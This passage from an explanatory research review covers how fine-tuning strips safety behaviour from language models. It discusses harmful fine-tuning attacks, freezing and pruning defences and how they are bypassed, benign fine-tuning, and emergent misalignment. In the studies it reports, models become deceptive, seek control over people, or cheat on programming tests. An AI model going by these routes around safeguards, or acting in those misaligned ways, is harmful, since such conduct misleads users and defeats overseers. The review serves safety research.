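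The experiment had correctly located the damage from one attack, but other changes could produce the same behavior. In the linear example, freezing layers would prevent movement in some dimensions. This can lengthen the route to a model without refusals, but blocks it only if no route exists through the other dimensions. As the researchers froze more of the Llama model, the total change to its weights shrank to 0.55 of the unrestricted amount, while the average change to each unfrozen matrix grew to 1.57 times its former size.

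Freezing often helped when there were fewer harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model explicitly refused after fine-tuning. As a control, the researchers froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network to check whether the position of the frozen layers mattered.

| Model | Few examples | No layers frozen | Located layers frozen | Other end frozen | Located layers frozen, 100 examples |
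|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% | 0–1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% | 0–2% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% | 0–3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% | 0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% | 0–1% |

On Yi-1.5-9B, freezing either end worked about equally well. The sixth model, OLMo-2-13B, kept refusing at the low doses even with nothing frozen. On Llama-3.1-8B, the protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they froze individual weights instead of layers. With about two-thirds of all weights frozen, 89 percent of attacks succeeded after training on 100 ordinary examples, compared with 94 percent when nothing was frozen.

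Freezing could be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning and worries about accidents. When 5 of a customer's 100 training examples were harmful, the partly frozen Llama model still learned the customer's task and refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests. When 15 were harmful, it refused 8 to 14 percent, so an attacker could get around the protection by including more harmful examples.

Counting explicit refusals somewhat exaggerates the failure at 100 examples. In the runs with frozen layers, 30 percent of the answers were rated safe by a separate safety classifier despite containing no standard refusal phrase, compared with 7 percent without freezing. Many of these answers restated the request and called it illegal or unethical. The classifier still rated 23 to 92 percent of answers unsafe, depending on the model.

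Lee and colleagues also tried to repair models after the attack. They took the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights and removed its two strongest directions, which restored refusals to between 76 and 100 percent on four models. But this worked reliably only after short training runs that changed a limited set of weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, longer training that changed more weights reduced the recovery to about a third of the original refusal rate, and an attack designed to defeat the repair reduced it to zero.

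Restoring the single refusal direction worked less well. On Llama-3.1-8B, writing it back into the activations raised refusals to 37 percent at best, compared with 92 percent originally. On Qwen2.5-14B, one version of the repair brought refusals back to 98 percent, but the model also refused 66 percent of plainly benign requests. Erasing one direction is enough to stop a model from refusing, but fine-tuning evidently makes a more complicated change.

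These experiments used at most 100 examples from one set of harmful training data. The freezing defense failed even at that size, so it would probably fail against larger attacks too.

### Removing the ability to answer harmfully

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to remove models' ability to write harmful answers while keeping their other abilities. They pruned the models, which means they set selected weights to zero. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

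To choose the weights, the researchers collected 412 harmful requests and generated answers using a version of the same model with its refusals disabled. For each answer, they computed the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer. For each weight, they also computed the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. A weight's importance score is its value multiplied by its gradient.

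Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly the negative of this score. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2, for example, has a score of −0.1. Deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. Strongly negative scores therefore identify the weights that help most with producing harmful answers.

Some of these weights also help with ordinary tasks, so the researchers computed a second score on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and spared any weight that ranked high on it. The weights left on the first list made up about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

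A chat model refuses most harmful requests, so testing whether it can still answer them means getting around its refusals. When Orgad and colleagues supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, pruning cut the StrongREJECT score of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.55 to 0.04. In a harder test on other requests, they also disabled the model's refusals, and pruning cut the score only from 0.67 to 0.35. The smaller pruned Qwen model scored 0.13 in that test and the larger one scored 0.46, so the larger one also kept much of the ability. Where pruning worked, a model that could no longer refuse often produced repetitive or incoherent text.

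General capability declined a little. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68 to 64 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 69 to 65 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused too often. Llama-3.1-8B refused 70.1 percent of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3 percent before pruning. Qwen2.5-14B still answered nearly all of them but usually apologized first.

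Pruning the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had essentially no effect on harmfulness or general capability. As a second control, the researchers tested whether the method can isolate any ability by using it to look for weights behind factual knowledge. As they pruned these weights, trivia accuracy and harmful answering declined together. Factual knowledge appears to share many more of its weights with other abilities than harmful answering does.

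Harmful answers on different subjects depend on some of the same weights. Orgad and colleagues identified the weights for one type of harm, such as malware, pruned them, and tested the model on another type, such as hate speech, after removing any requests that involved both. Pruning for one type substantially reduced harmful answers of almost every other type. The weights for different types of harm overlapped considerably with each other but hardly at all with the weights for trivia.

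### How safety training changes the separation

Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answering was easier to separate from benign capability after safety training. They pruned base and chat models to different degrees and recorded the largest drop in harmfulness they could get without lowering trivia accuracy by more than five percentage points. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the drop was 47.5 percent for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 92.2 percent for the chat version.

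The researchers could trace how this develops in OLMo-3-7B by testing saved versions from six successive stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers, and in direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favor the better of two answers. The researchers ran the harder test, with refusals disabled, only from supervised fine-tuning onward.

| Last stage completed | Drop in harmfulness, opening supplied | Drop with refusals also disabled |
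|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | Not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | Not tested |
| Long-context training | 70.4% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more, and much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers disabled refusals. From DPO onward, pruning also directly impaired the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, resembles the earlier stage. With refusals disabled, pruning reduced its harmful output by only 12.2 percent.

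These comparisons are not controlled experiments. Each OLMo version has had more training of every kind than the one before, so the effect may not come from DPO in particular. The base Qwen models look like an exception, because harmful answering was already easy to separate from general capability in them. But they also refused some harmful requests, which suggests that their pretraining data included examples of refusal. The results also varied with size among Qwen2.5 chat models. Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answering from general capability at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so at 7 billion with a significant loss, and did best at 14 and 32 billion.

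The ability to give harmful answers is easy to separate, but its removal isn't durable. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored much of this ability, which means that pruning had left most of the underlying knowledge in place. The recovery was incomplete. An AI judge rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user on a scale from 1 to 10, and the median for the unpruned models after the same fine-tuning was 9. The pruned models gave more answers that scored between 1 and 4. Some of these had the format and vocabulary of harmful instructions but no usable details, and StrongREJECT often rated them nearly as high as answers that were actually harmful.

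The same method also reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can appear after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, used its answers to identify the responsible weights, and pruned those weights from the original model. When they then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same data, it learned to give bad medical advice as readily as the unpruned model had, but misbehaved less on unrelated questions. Pruning weights identified with one kind of bad advice usually also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. Pruning the weights behind answers to harmful requests helped only occasionally, so harmful answers and emergent misalignment seem to involve largely different weights.

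### Which of these links run deep

Pruning can show that a model needs certain weights for a behavior, but not that those weights are sufficient for it. When Orgad and colleagues kept only the weights they had identified and set all the others to zero, the model stopped working. Composing a harmful answer requires grammar, facts and reasoning, so a model can't do it without general ability, though it can lose much of its ability to answer harmfully and keep most of its general ability.

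Recognizing harm appears to be more deeply connected to general language understanding. Base models already have most of this ability, and Orgad and colleagues found no way to remove it from Llama-3.1-8B without damaging others. As they pruned the weights the model used to answer whether a request was harmful, its trivia accuracy and ability to write coherently collapsed too.

Qwen2.5-14B seems to contradict this. After pruning, it answered "no" almost every time it was asked whether a request was harmful, while its trivia accuracy fell only from 69 to 66 percent. But it also answered "no" for harmless requests, so it may have lost its tendency to answer "yes" rather than its ability to recognize harm. Its average on six reasoning tests, one of which consists of yes-or-no questions, fell from 66 to 51 percent.

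The link between recognition and refusal looks much weaker. Lee and colleagues' models still distinguished harmful prompts internally when they refused almost nothing. The pruned Qwen model provides some evidence that a model can also refuse without recognizing harm, because it still refused 81 percent of harmful requests while denying that they were harmful. The two abilities also differ in how widely they are spread through the network. Many parts of the network carry information about harm, but pruning refusal weights in just five to seven consecutive layers removed refusals about as well as pruning them throughout the network. In Llama-3.1-8B these were layers 11 to 15, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that overwriting layer 15 restored refusals.

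Some evidence suggests that the abilities to refuse harmful requests and to recognize them overlap. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind refusal, the models also got worse at saying whether a request was harmful. Even with the gentler of two pruning methods, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-14B identified fell from 99 to 63 percent. Llama-3.1-8B began to call many harmless requests harmful. But fine-tuning removed refusals in Lee and colleagues' models while leaving most of their internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests intact, so a model can stop refusing without losing its ability to recognize harm.

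Because a fine-tuned model still recognizes harm, a company that hosts one might monitor its activations for harmful requests instead of relying on it to refuse. Lee and colleagues leave open whether this would work, and because fine-tuning shifted the cutoffs, the monitor would need recalibrating afterward. It also would not protect open-weight models, since anyone running a downloaded copy could leave the monitor out.

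## Ordinary customization: safety lost while a useful skill is learned

Most people who fine-tune a chat model want it to do something useful, such as summarize contracts or solve math problems. Training on ordinary data with no intent to weaken safety is called benign fine-tuning, and it often weakens safety anyway. If learning the skill causes the loss, safety and capability are negatively coupled, and everyone who customizes a model has to trade one for the other. But better training could avoid the loss if it comes from how people train.

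### The early experiments

In the 2023 study that removed refusals with ten harmful examples, Qi and colleagues also trained models on popular sets of ordinary instructions. One pass through Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo by 26 percentage points, and one pass through a similar dataset, Dolly, raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 percent. With Meta's recommended settings, the rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent on Alpaca and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent on Dolly. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made models more harmful, but more passes through the data did not necessarily do so.

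Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. New training might overwrite the model's safety training, or helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict. Only the second would be a negative coupling.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, showed how much the choice of data matters. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on different sets of 100 examples, then gave each resulting model 520 harmful instructions. The table shows the share of answers that an AI judge gave the worst harmfulness rating, averaged over five runs.

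| 100 training examples | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Dolly, random | 8.2% |
| Alpaca, random | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, requests for lists | 39.4% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math), random | 41.0% |
| Alpaca, math | 56.3% |
| Openly harmful | 65.8% |
| Alpaca, the most damaging subset found | 71.0% |

In the GSM8K row, harmful answers rose by 41 points, while accuracy on 500 GSM8K test questions rose only from 18.4 to 21.0 percent. Fine-tuning on requests for lists raised harmful answers by about as much, though it's hard to see what skill those requests teach. He and colleagues conjecture that lists and calculations make the model more likely to begin with something other than a refusal, which fits the finding that safety training acts mostly on the first few words.

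They also found 100 GSM8K examples that led to harmful answers only 19.4 percent of the time, and they describe the resulting accuracy, 19.2 percent, as similar. But accuracy rose by 0.8 points instead of 2.6, and these gains are too small to show whether the safer model had also learned less. If it had learned as much, the result would be good evidence against a negative coupling.

### Training until the skill is learned

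A customer who wants a math tutor trains the model until it is good at math. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that safety researchers have mostly ignored this goal and chosen their training settings arbitrarily. For example, the experiments on SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two widely cited defenses, differed in the layers trained, adapter rank, learning rate, number of training passes, harmful test questions and judges. The published results therefore don't show which defense works better, or whether either leaves the customer with a model worth using.

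Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on five datasets. Four have answers that a program can check (GSM8K, science problems with worked reasoning, multiple-choice science questions, and yes-or-no reading questions), and the fifth, Alpaca, does not. They trained adapters with four combinations of rank and layers for five passes each, and tested every model after each pass. For the checkable datasets, they then picked the most accurate version, as a practitioner would. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks, using Meta's Llama Guard 3 as the main judge.

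Safety generally fell during the first two passes and then improved, while accuracy kept rising in nearly all cases. A study that stops after one pass, as Qi and colleagues' main experiment did, may therefore measure a model when it is near its least safe and has not yet learned the task. The table compares each original model with its most accurate fine-tuned version.

| Model | Math accuracy | Harmful answers, math | Science accuracy | Harmful answers, science |
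|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.7% → 35.8% | 9.4% → 11.2% | 26.1% → 55.4% | 9.4% → 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% | 48.1% → 74.1% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% | 29.5% → 75.3% | 27.0% → 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.4% → 76.8% | 6.8% → 7.0% | 23.7% → 77.7% | 6.8% → 5.7% |

Accuracy rose by 15 to 54 points. The share of harmful answers rose in four of the eight cases, by at most 1.8 points, and fell in the other four. Some of the accuracy gain probably came from the model learning the expected answer format, since a starting score of 44 percent on grade-school math is implausibly low for Qwen3-8B. Even so, a strong negative coupling between accuracy and safety would have increased harmful answers more than this.

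Training on the multiple-choice questions taught Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for help with a crime. Llama Guard labeled many of these letters unsafe, so the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0 to 48.7 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 6.8 to 35.8 percent for Qwen3-8B, although the models had lost capability rather than safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring whether answers are coherent, which they did by checking how predictable the text was to a separate language model.

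The choice of benchmark can also reverse a conclusion. After training on math, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on one of the four sets of harmful prompts, but more on another.

They also compared ordinary adapters with SafeLoRA, which takes the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment training and projects fine-tuning updates onto it when they stray too far. On math, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.8 percent, within a point of the ordinary adapter, and gave harmful answers 3.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.1 percent for the original model. So this model could learn nearly all of the skill and end up safer than it started. On the science problems, however, SafeLoRA lowered the same model's accuracy by at least four points, and when Qwen3-8B was trained on those problems, it made both accuracy and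 safety worse.

All of these runs used adapters, which may partly explain the mild result. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples. Full fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 6.2 to 75.4 percent, while an adapter left it at 2.4 percent. But full fine-tuning also cut the model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0, and to 28.0 with 5,000 examples, not far above guessing. Developers would not release a model that had lost this much capability, so the full fine-tuning results are better evidence of general damage than of how much safety is lost when a model learns a useful skill.

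Training with adapters doesn't guarantee that a model stays safe either. After adapter training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the Llama model gave unsafe answers 44.8 percent of the time and scored 65.3 on MMLU. Since Alpaca has no accuracy goal, we can't say whether a customer would have needed that much training.

### The curvature account

It's still puzzling that fine-tuning on ordinary data damages safety at all, because an update for an unrelated task should, by chance alone, be almost perpendicular to the directions safety depends on. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that updates do start out perpendicular to these directions but then bend into them.

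They describe a model's sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, F, which measures how strongly its predictions respond to small changes in the weights. For a small change d, the loss of safety is roughly half of dᵀFd. The same movement therefore costs far more safety in a direction where F is large, which they call a direction of high curvature. The theory has three conditions:

- Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all of the curvature for safety lies in a small number of directions.
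- Initial orthogonality: the first fine-tuning step has almost no component along those directions.
- Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the slope of the fine-tuning loss turns toward those directions at a rate above some minimum.

A model with two weights, x and y, illustrates this. Suppose safety depends only on y, with a safety loss of ½cy², where c is the curvature. The fine-tuning loss is −x + kxy, and training starts at x = y = 0.

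At the start, changing y has no effect on the fine-tuning loss, so training only increases x. Once x is positive, lowering y also reduces the fine-tuning loss, at a rate of kx. After a short time t, x has grown to about t and y has fallen to about −kt²/2. The safety loss is then about ck²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time makes it sixteen times as large.

Springer and colleagues derive that, in the general case, safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time, because drift into the sensitive directions grows with the square of time and the loss grows with the square of the drift. The loss stays almost flat at first and then climbs steeply, which could explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly. If the first training step already points partly into the sensitive directions, drift is proportional to time, so the loss begins immediately but grows only with the square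 of time.

The derivation assumes that the original model is already optimal at the safety behavior, though an appendix relaxes this to a local condition. It also assumes smooth losses and training that follows the slope continuously, whereas real training takes discrete, noisy steps. The law covers only a short initial period of unspecified length, and the coupling must be strong enough to outweigh any rotation of the sensitive directions during training.

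The proof also has a gap. The guaranteed safety loss includes an error term that can be as large as a multiple of t³, which is bigger than t⁴ near the start of training. At t = 0.1, for example, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. The fourth-power law therefore follows only if the error is much smaller than the proof's bound. In the two-weight example, the error is zero.

The experiments support parts of the theory but don't test the law. In two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, the curvature for safe answers was concentrated in a few directions. The researchers scored each fine-tuning update by how far it moved the weights in those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated damaging datasets from harmless ones, but with adapters it didn't. They never measured the curvature coupling, because computing it for models of this size takes too much compute.

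The loss of safety that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" follows only when all of the theory's conditions hold, and some of their own results suggest that they don't always hold. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after an adapter was trained on 100 math problems. Qwen3-1.7B went from 1.24 to 3.63 with the same data. If the theory is right, the coupling must differ greatly between these models, and measuring it would be the obvious next step.

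### The routing account

Guo and colleagues conclude that when a model loses its safety behavior after fine-tuning on ordinary data, it still represents harmful requests as harmful, but its late layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. Earlier studies using probes had shown that recognition of harm also survives harmful fine-tuning.

They first measured curvature in Llama-3.1-8B, using harmful prompts paired with refusals. Extra safety training on 10,000 examples lowered the curvature by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it again, mainly in the last few layers, and by a factor of 11.2 in one component of the final layer. In a model trained for science questions, the same fine-tuning raised curvature in that component by a factor of only 1.2.

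Next they read out the model's activations after each layer as if the network ended there, and compared the scores of words that begin a refusal with those of words that begin a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

Finally, they copied the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model at the point where the answer begins. This restored 96.9 percent of the original margin between refusal and compliance. The result is weak evidence for their conclusion that the final layer causes the failure, because almost nothing happens after that layer except the conversion of activations into word scores. Copying its output would restore the refusal wherever in the network the damage was. Copying at earlier layers is a more informative test.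 It had less effect, but they changed only one position in the text. After harmful fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues overwrote every position and found that a much earlier layer was enough.

The curvature measurements have a similar weakness. Curvature measured on refusals tends to be low when a model refuses confidently and to rise as it becomes less sure. The increase in the last layers might therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

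Guo and colleagues also point to how easily safety returns. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Forcing the answer to open with a refusal phrase, without any retraining, cut unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the model with the most safety training. This is weak evidence that some safety training survived fine-tuning, because the phrase works almost as well on a base model that never had any. Quick relearning is better evidence, though the experiment lacks a comparison with a base model given the same ten examples. A model might also change quickly because of elasticity, a proposed tendency to drift back toward pretraining behavior, but that would more readily explain a return to compliance than to refusal.

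### What would tell them apart

The two accounts differ in emphasis, but in both, refusals depend on a few sensitive directions that ordinary data can disturb without containing anything harmful. Both also suggest that careful data selection is unlikely to be enough. Guo and colleagues tested this with the Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, and unsafe answers still exceeded 52 percent in every version of Llama they tried.

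The two accounts differ on the state of the model before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues place safety in a region of sharp curvature from the start, whereas Guo and colleagues find that safety training makes the region flatter and fine-tuning sharpens it again. These findings don't fully contradict each other, because curvature can be low overall and still be concentrated in a few directions. Both accounts could be true if the weight updates bend during fine-tuning and the late layers break as a result.

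Saving the model after every early training step and measuring its safety would test the curvature account. If the account is right, safety loss should grow with about the fourth power of training time when the first update is perpendicular to the sensitive directions, and with the square when it isn't. Another test would be to recompute those directions throughout training and remove each update's component along them. If refusals still disappeared, the training path's bending into those directions couldn't be the explanation.

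Researchers can test the routing account by freezing the late layers during benign fine-tuning. If the account is right, the model should keep most of its refusals. If it loses them anyway, the result would be harder to interpret, because harmful fine-tuning can break refusal elsewhere in the model when researchers freeze the layers it would normally damage.

### Repair without retraining

If fine-tuning only disconnects a model's refusal behavior, it should be possible to restore that behavior without further training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on five publicly available models that other developers had customized for medicine, law or finance. Its method, SPECTRA, uses the refusal direction from the original chat model to edit the weights of one layer in the customized model.

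Let r be the refusal direction and h the output of the edited component. The edit changes h to h + a(r·Ph)r, where a sets the strength and P keeps only the part of h that is most active on harmful prompts. This should make r·Ph large for harmful requests, giving a strong push toward refusal, with almost no push for harmless ones.

The table shows the success rates of harmful requests in each model's own field and of GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a request. The last column shows the change in refusals of 1,000 harmless instructions.

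| Customized model | Harmful requests in its field | GCG attack | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% → 7.0% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 points |

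The repair worked far better on some models than others, and the Llama finance model barely improved on requests in its own field. Chhabra and colleagues don't give the original chat models' scores on these tests, so it's unclear how much of the lost refusal behavior the repair restored. They also tuned the strength of the repair for each model. The three Llama models already refused every plain harmful request in a general test before the repair, so customization had mainly weakened their resistance to specialized requests and jailbreaks.

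Capability changed little. Scores on medical exams stayed the same, and scores on legal and financial tests rose or fell by about three points at most. The Gemma finance model, whose safety had improved the most, lost five points on a reading test and 3.5 on a test of logical inference. No other model lost more than 2.5 points on any of the five general benchmarks. Results on long conversations were too low from the start and too erratic to be very informative.

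This is better evidence for disconnection than a forced refusal phrase. The edit pushes toward refusal only when the model's own activations resemble those for harmful prompts, and it contains no list of forbidden subjects. Since false refusals hardly rose, the customized models must still have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and their later layers must still have been able to turn a strong enough signal into a refusal.

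However, the signal itself had weakened. Chhabra and colleagues found that in the Llama medical model, harmful and harmless prompts were closer together along the refusal direction by layer 13 than in the original model. That layer also contributed about a quarter less along this direction. Almost none of this drop came from changes to the layer's own weights, so the loss must have begun in earlier layers.

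That is hard to reconcile with a failure confined to the last layers, at least in this model. Guo and colleagues studied different models after much shorter training, and benign fine-tuning may well disrupt the process that leads to refusal in more than one place.

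## Emergent misalignment: bad conduct that spreads from a narrow task

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave on subjects the examples never mention. It may still refuse harmful requests, but it gives harmful answers to harmless questions. The experiments therefore test a part of safe conduct that counting refusals would miss.

### The insecure-code experiment

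Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for, what it would do as ruler of the world, and what a bored person might do. On eight of these questions, about 20 percent of the answers were misaligned, and some expressed a desire to harm or control people.

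Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. The model stayed aligned when the team trained it on secure code, and also when the answers contained vulnerabilities but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. So neither training on code nor the vulnerabilities were enough to cause the misalignment. It seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant, because slipping a flaw into an unsuspecting user's program is a betrayal, unlike supplying one on request.

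The 20 percent is a high estimate, since Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment and found that 7.5 percent of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2 percent after training on secure code. They also ran broader tests, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common falsehoods. A higher score is better in every row.

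| Test of GPT-4o | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, 8 chosen questions | Not given | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| Alignment, 48 questions | Not given | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Alignment, 240 unfinished sentences | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Deception test | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

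Training on insecure code made the model more deceptive and less truthful but barely changed its refusals. A developer who checked only refusals after fine-tuning would have missed both problems.

### Kinds of misconduct that share machinery

The training examples were all about code, so any effect on the model's opinions about humanity had to come through parts of the network involved in both subjects. Suppose each kind of misconduct has its own direction in the model's weights, as safety and capability did in the linear example. If the angles between these directions are small, training that moves the model along one also moves it along the others.

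This is different from claiming that safety and capability share machinery. The kinds of misconduct could be closely linked to each other but independent of capability, in which case a model could gain or lose them all without reasoning any worse. Turner and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this. They fine-tuned models with 14 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, while 99 percent of their answers remained coherent. Coherence is only a weak test of capability, but it does rule out the general collapse that can accompany the loss of refusals.

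In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked directly for the shared mechanism. They first showed that the effect isn't limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers to the same questions did not. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, which counts against the idea that emergent misalignment is just the loss of that training.

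To see what had changed inside the model, the team used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates each activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Each f is a direction, called a feature, and each c measures how active that feature is. Most of the c's are zero for any given x, and many of the features correspond to something a person can recognize. The team trained the autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o's base model as it read pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They then narrowed these down:

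1. They compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad examples, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.
2. They steered the original model with each of these features by adding a multiple of f to its activations. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.
3. They subtracted the same features from the activations of the misaligned models, to check whether this reduced the misconduct.
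4. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly, to work out what it represented.

The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer harmless questions like a comic villain, and subtracting it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

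To find out why training on bad car advice activates the villain feature, the team added the feature to the original model and measured the model's loss on the training data. The loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice. Becoming a little more like this character is therefore a quick way to make the bad answers more likely. The model also picks up many of the character's other behaviors, which the training data doesn't contain.

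The persona account explains a lot, but no single mechanism controls every kind of misconduct. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. A model trained to cheat on programming tests scored zero on the main misalignment measure but deceived users more. Schreiber and Goldstein found that only 5 of 15 affected training runs worsened both general alignment and truthfulness. Orgad and colleagues' pruning results also suggest that the mechanisms behind different kinds of bad advice overlap heavily but are not identical.

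Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested how far the misconduct spreads. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing), and trained models to misbehave on one combination at a time. Misconduct spread easily from one subject to another but less easily from one task to another. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice but less likely to write misleading summaries.

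They also built a harmless artificial version of the problem. They trained a small model on invented symbol sequences where each task had two valid answers, and arbitrarily labeled one of them misaligned. Switching the model to that answer in one subject again carried over to others, and carried over further for tasks the model had learned well. This is a hint at most, because there were only six tasks. A possible explanation is that a well-learned task relies on one computation that all subjects share. If so, misconduct would spread more widely in more capable models, because the spread is a by-product of their ability to generalize.

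### Learning the task before the misconduct

If a narrow skill and broad misconduct depended on the same change to the weights, a model couldn't learn one without the other. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by saving models during training. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained matched versions on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and an AI judge rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly lower than its secure-code version.

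Only 2 of the 12 models were misaligned in both of two training runs: DeepSeek-V3.1, by 3.1 and 4.4 points, and Qwen3-235B, by 1.0 and 1.2 points. Three others were misaligned in one run. The low share is partly due to the choice of models, because nine of the 12 had 120 billion parameters or fewer. Of the three larger ones, two were misaligned in both runs and the third in one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that training on insecure code lowered the alignment of all four large models it tested, including GPT-4.1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The low share among the 12 is therefore not good evidence that emergent misalignment is rare in leading systems. With so few large models, though, the difference between larger and smaller models could come from something other than size.

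For each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the researchers looked for the last saved version that didn't differ significantly from its secure-code counterpart. They also measured how much of the run's final skill at writing insecure code that version had acquired.

| Model | Run | Last aligned version (of 40 steps) | Skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | Step 8 | 93% |
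| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | Step 8 | 100% |
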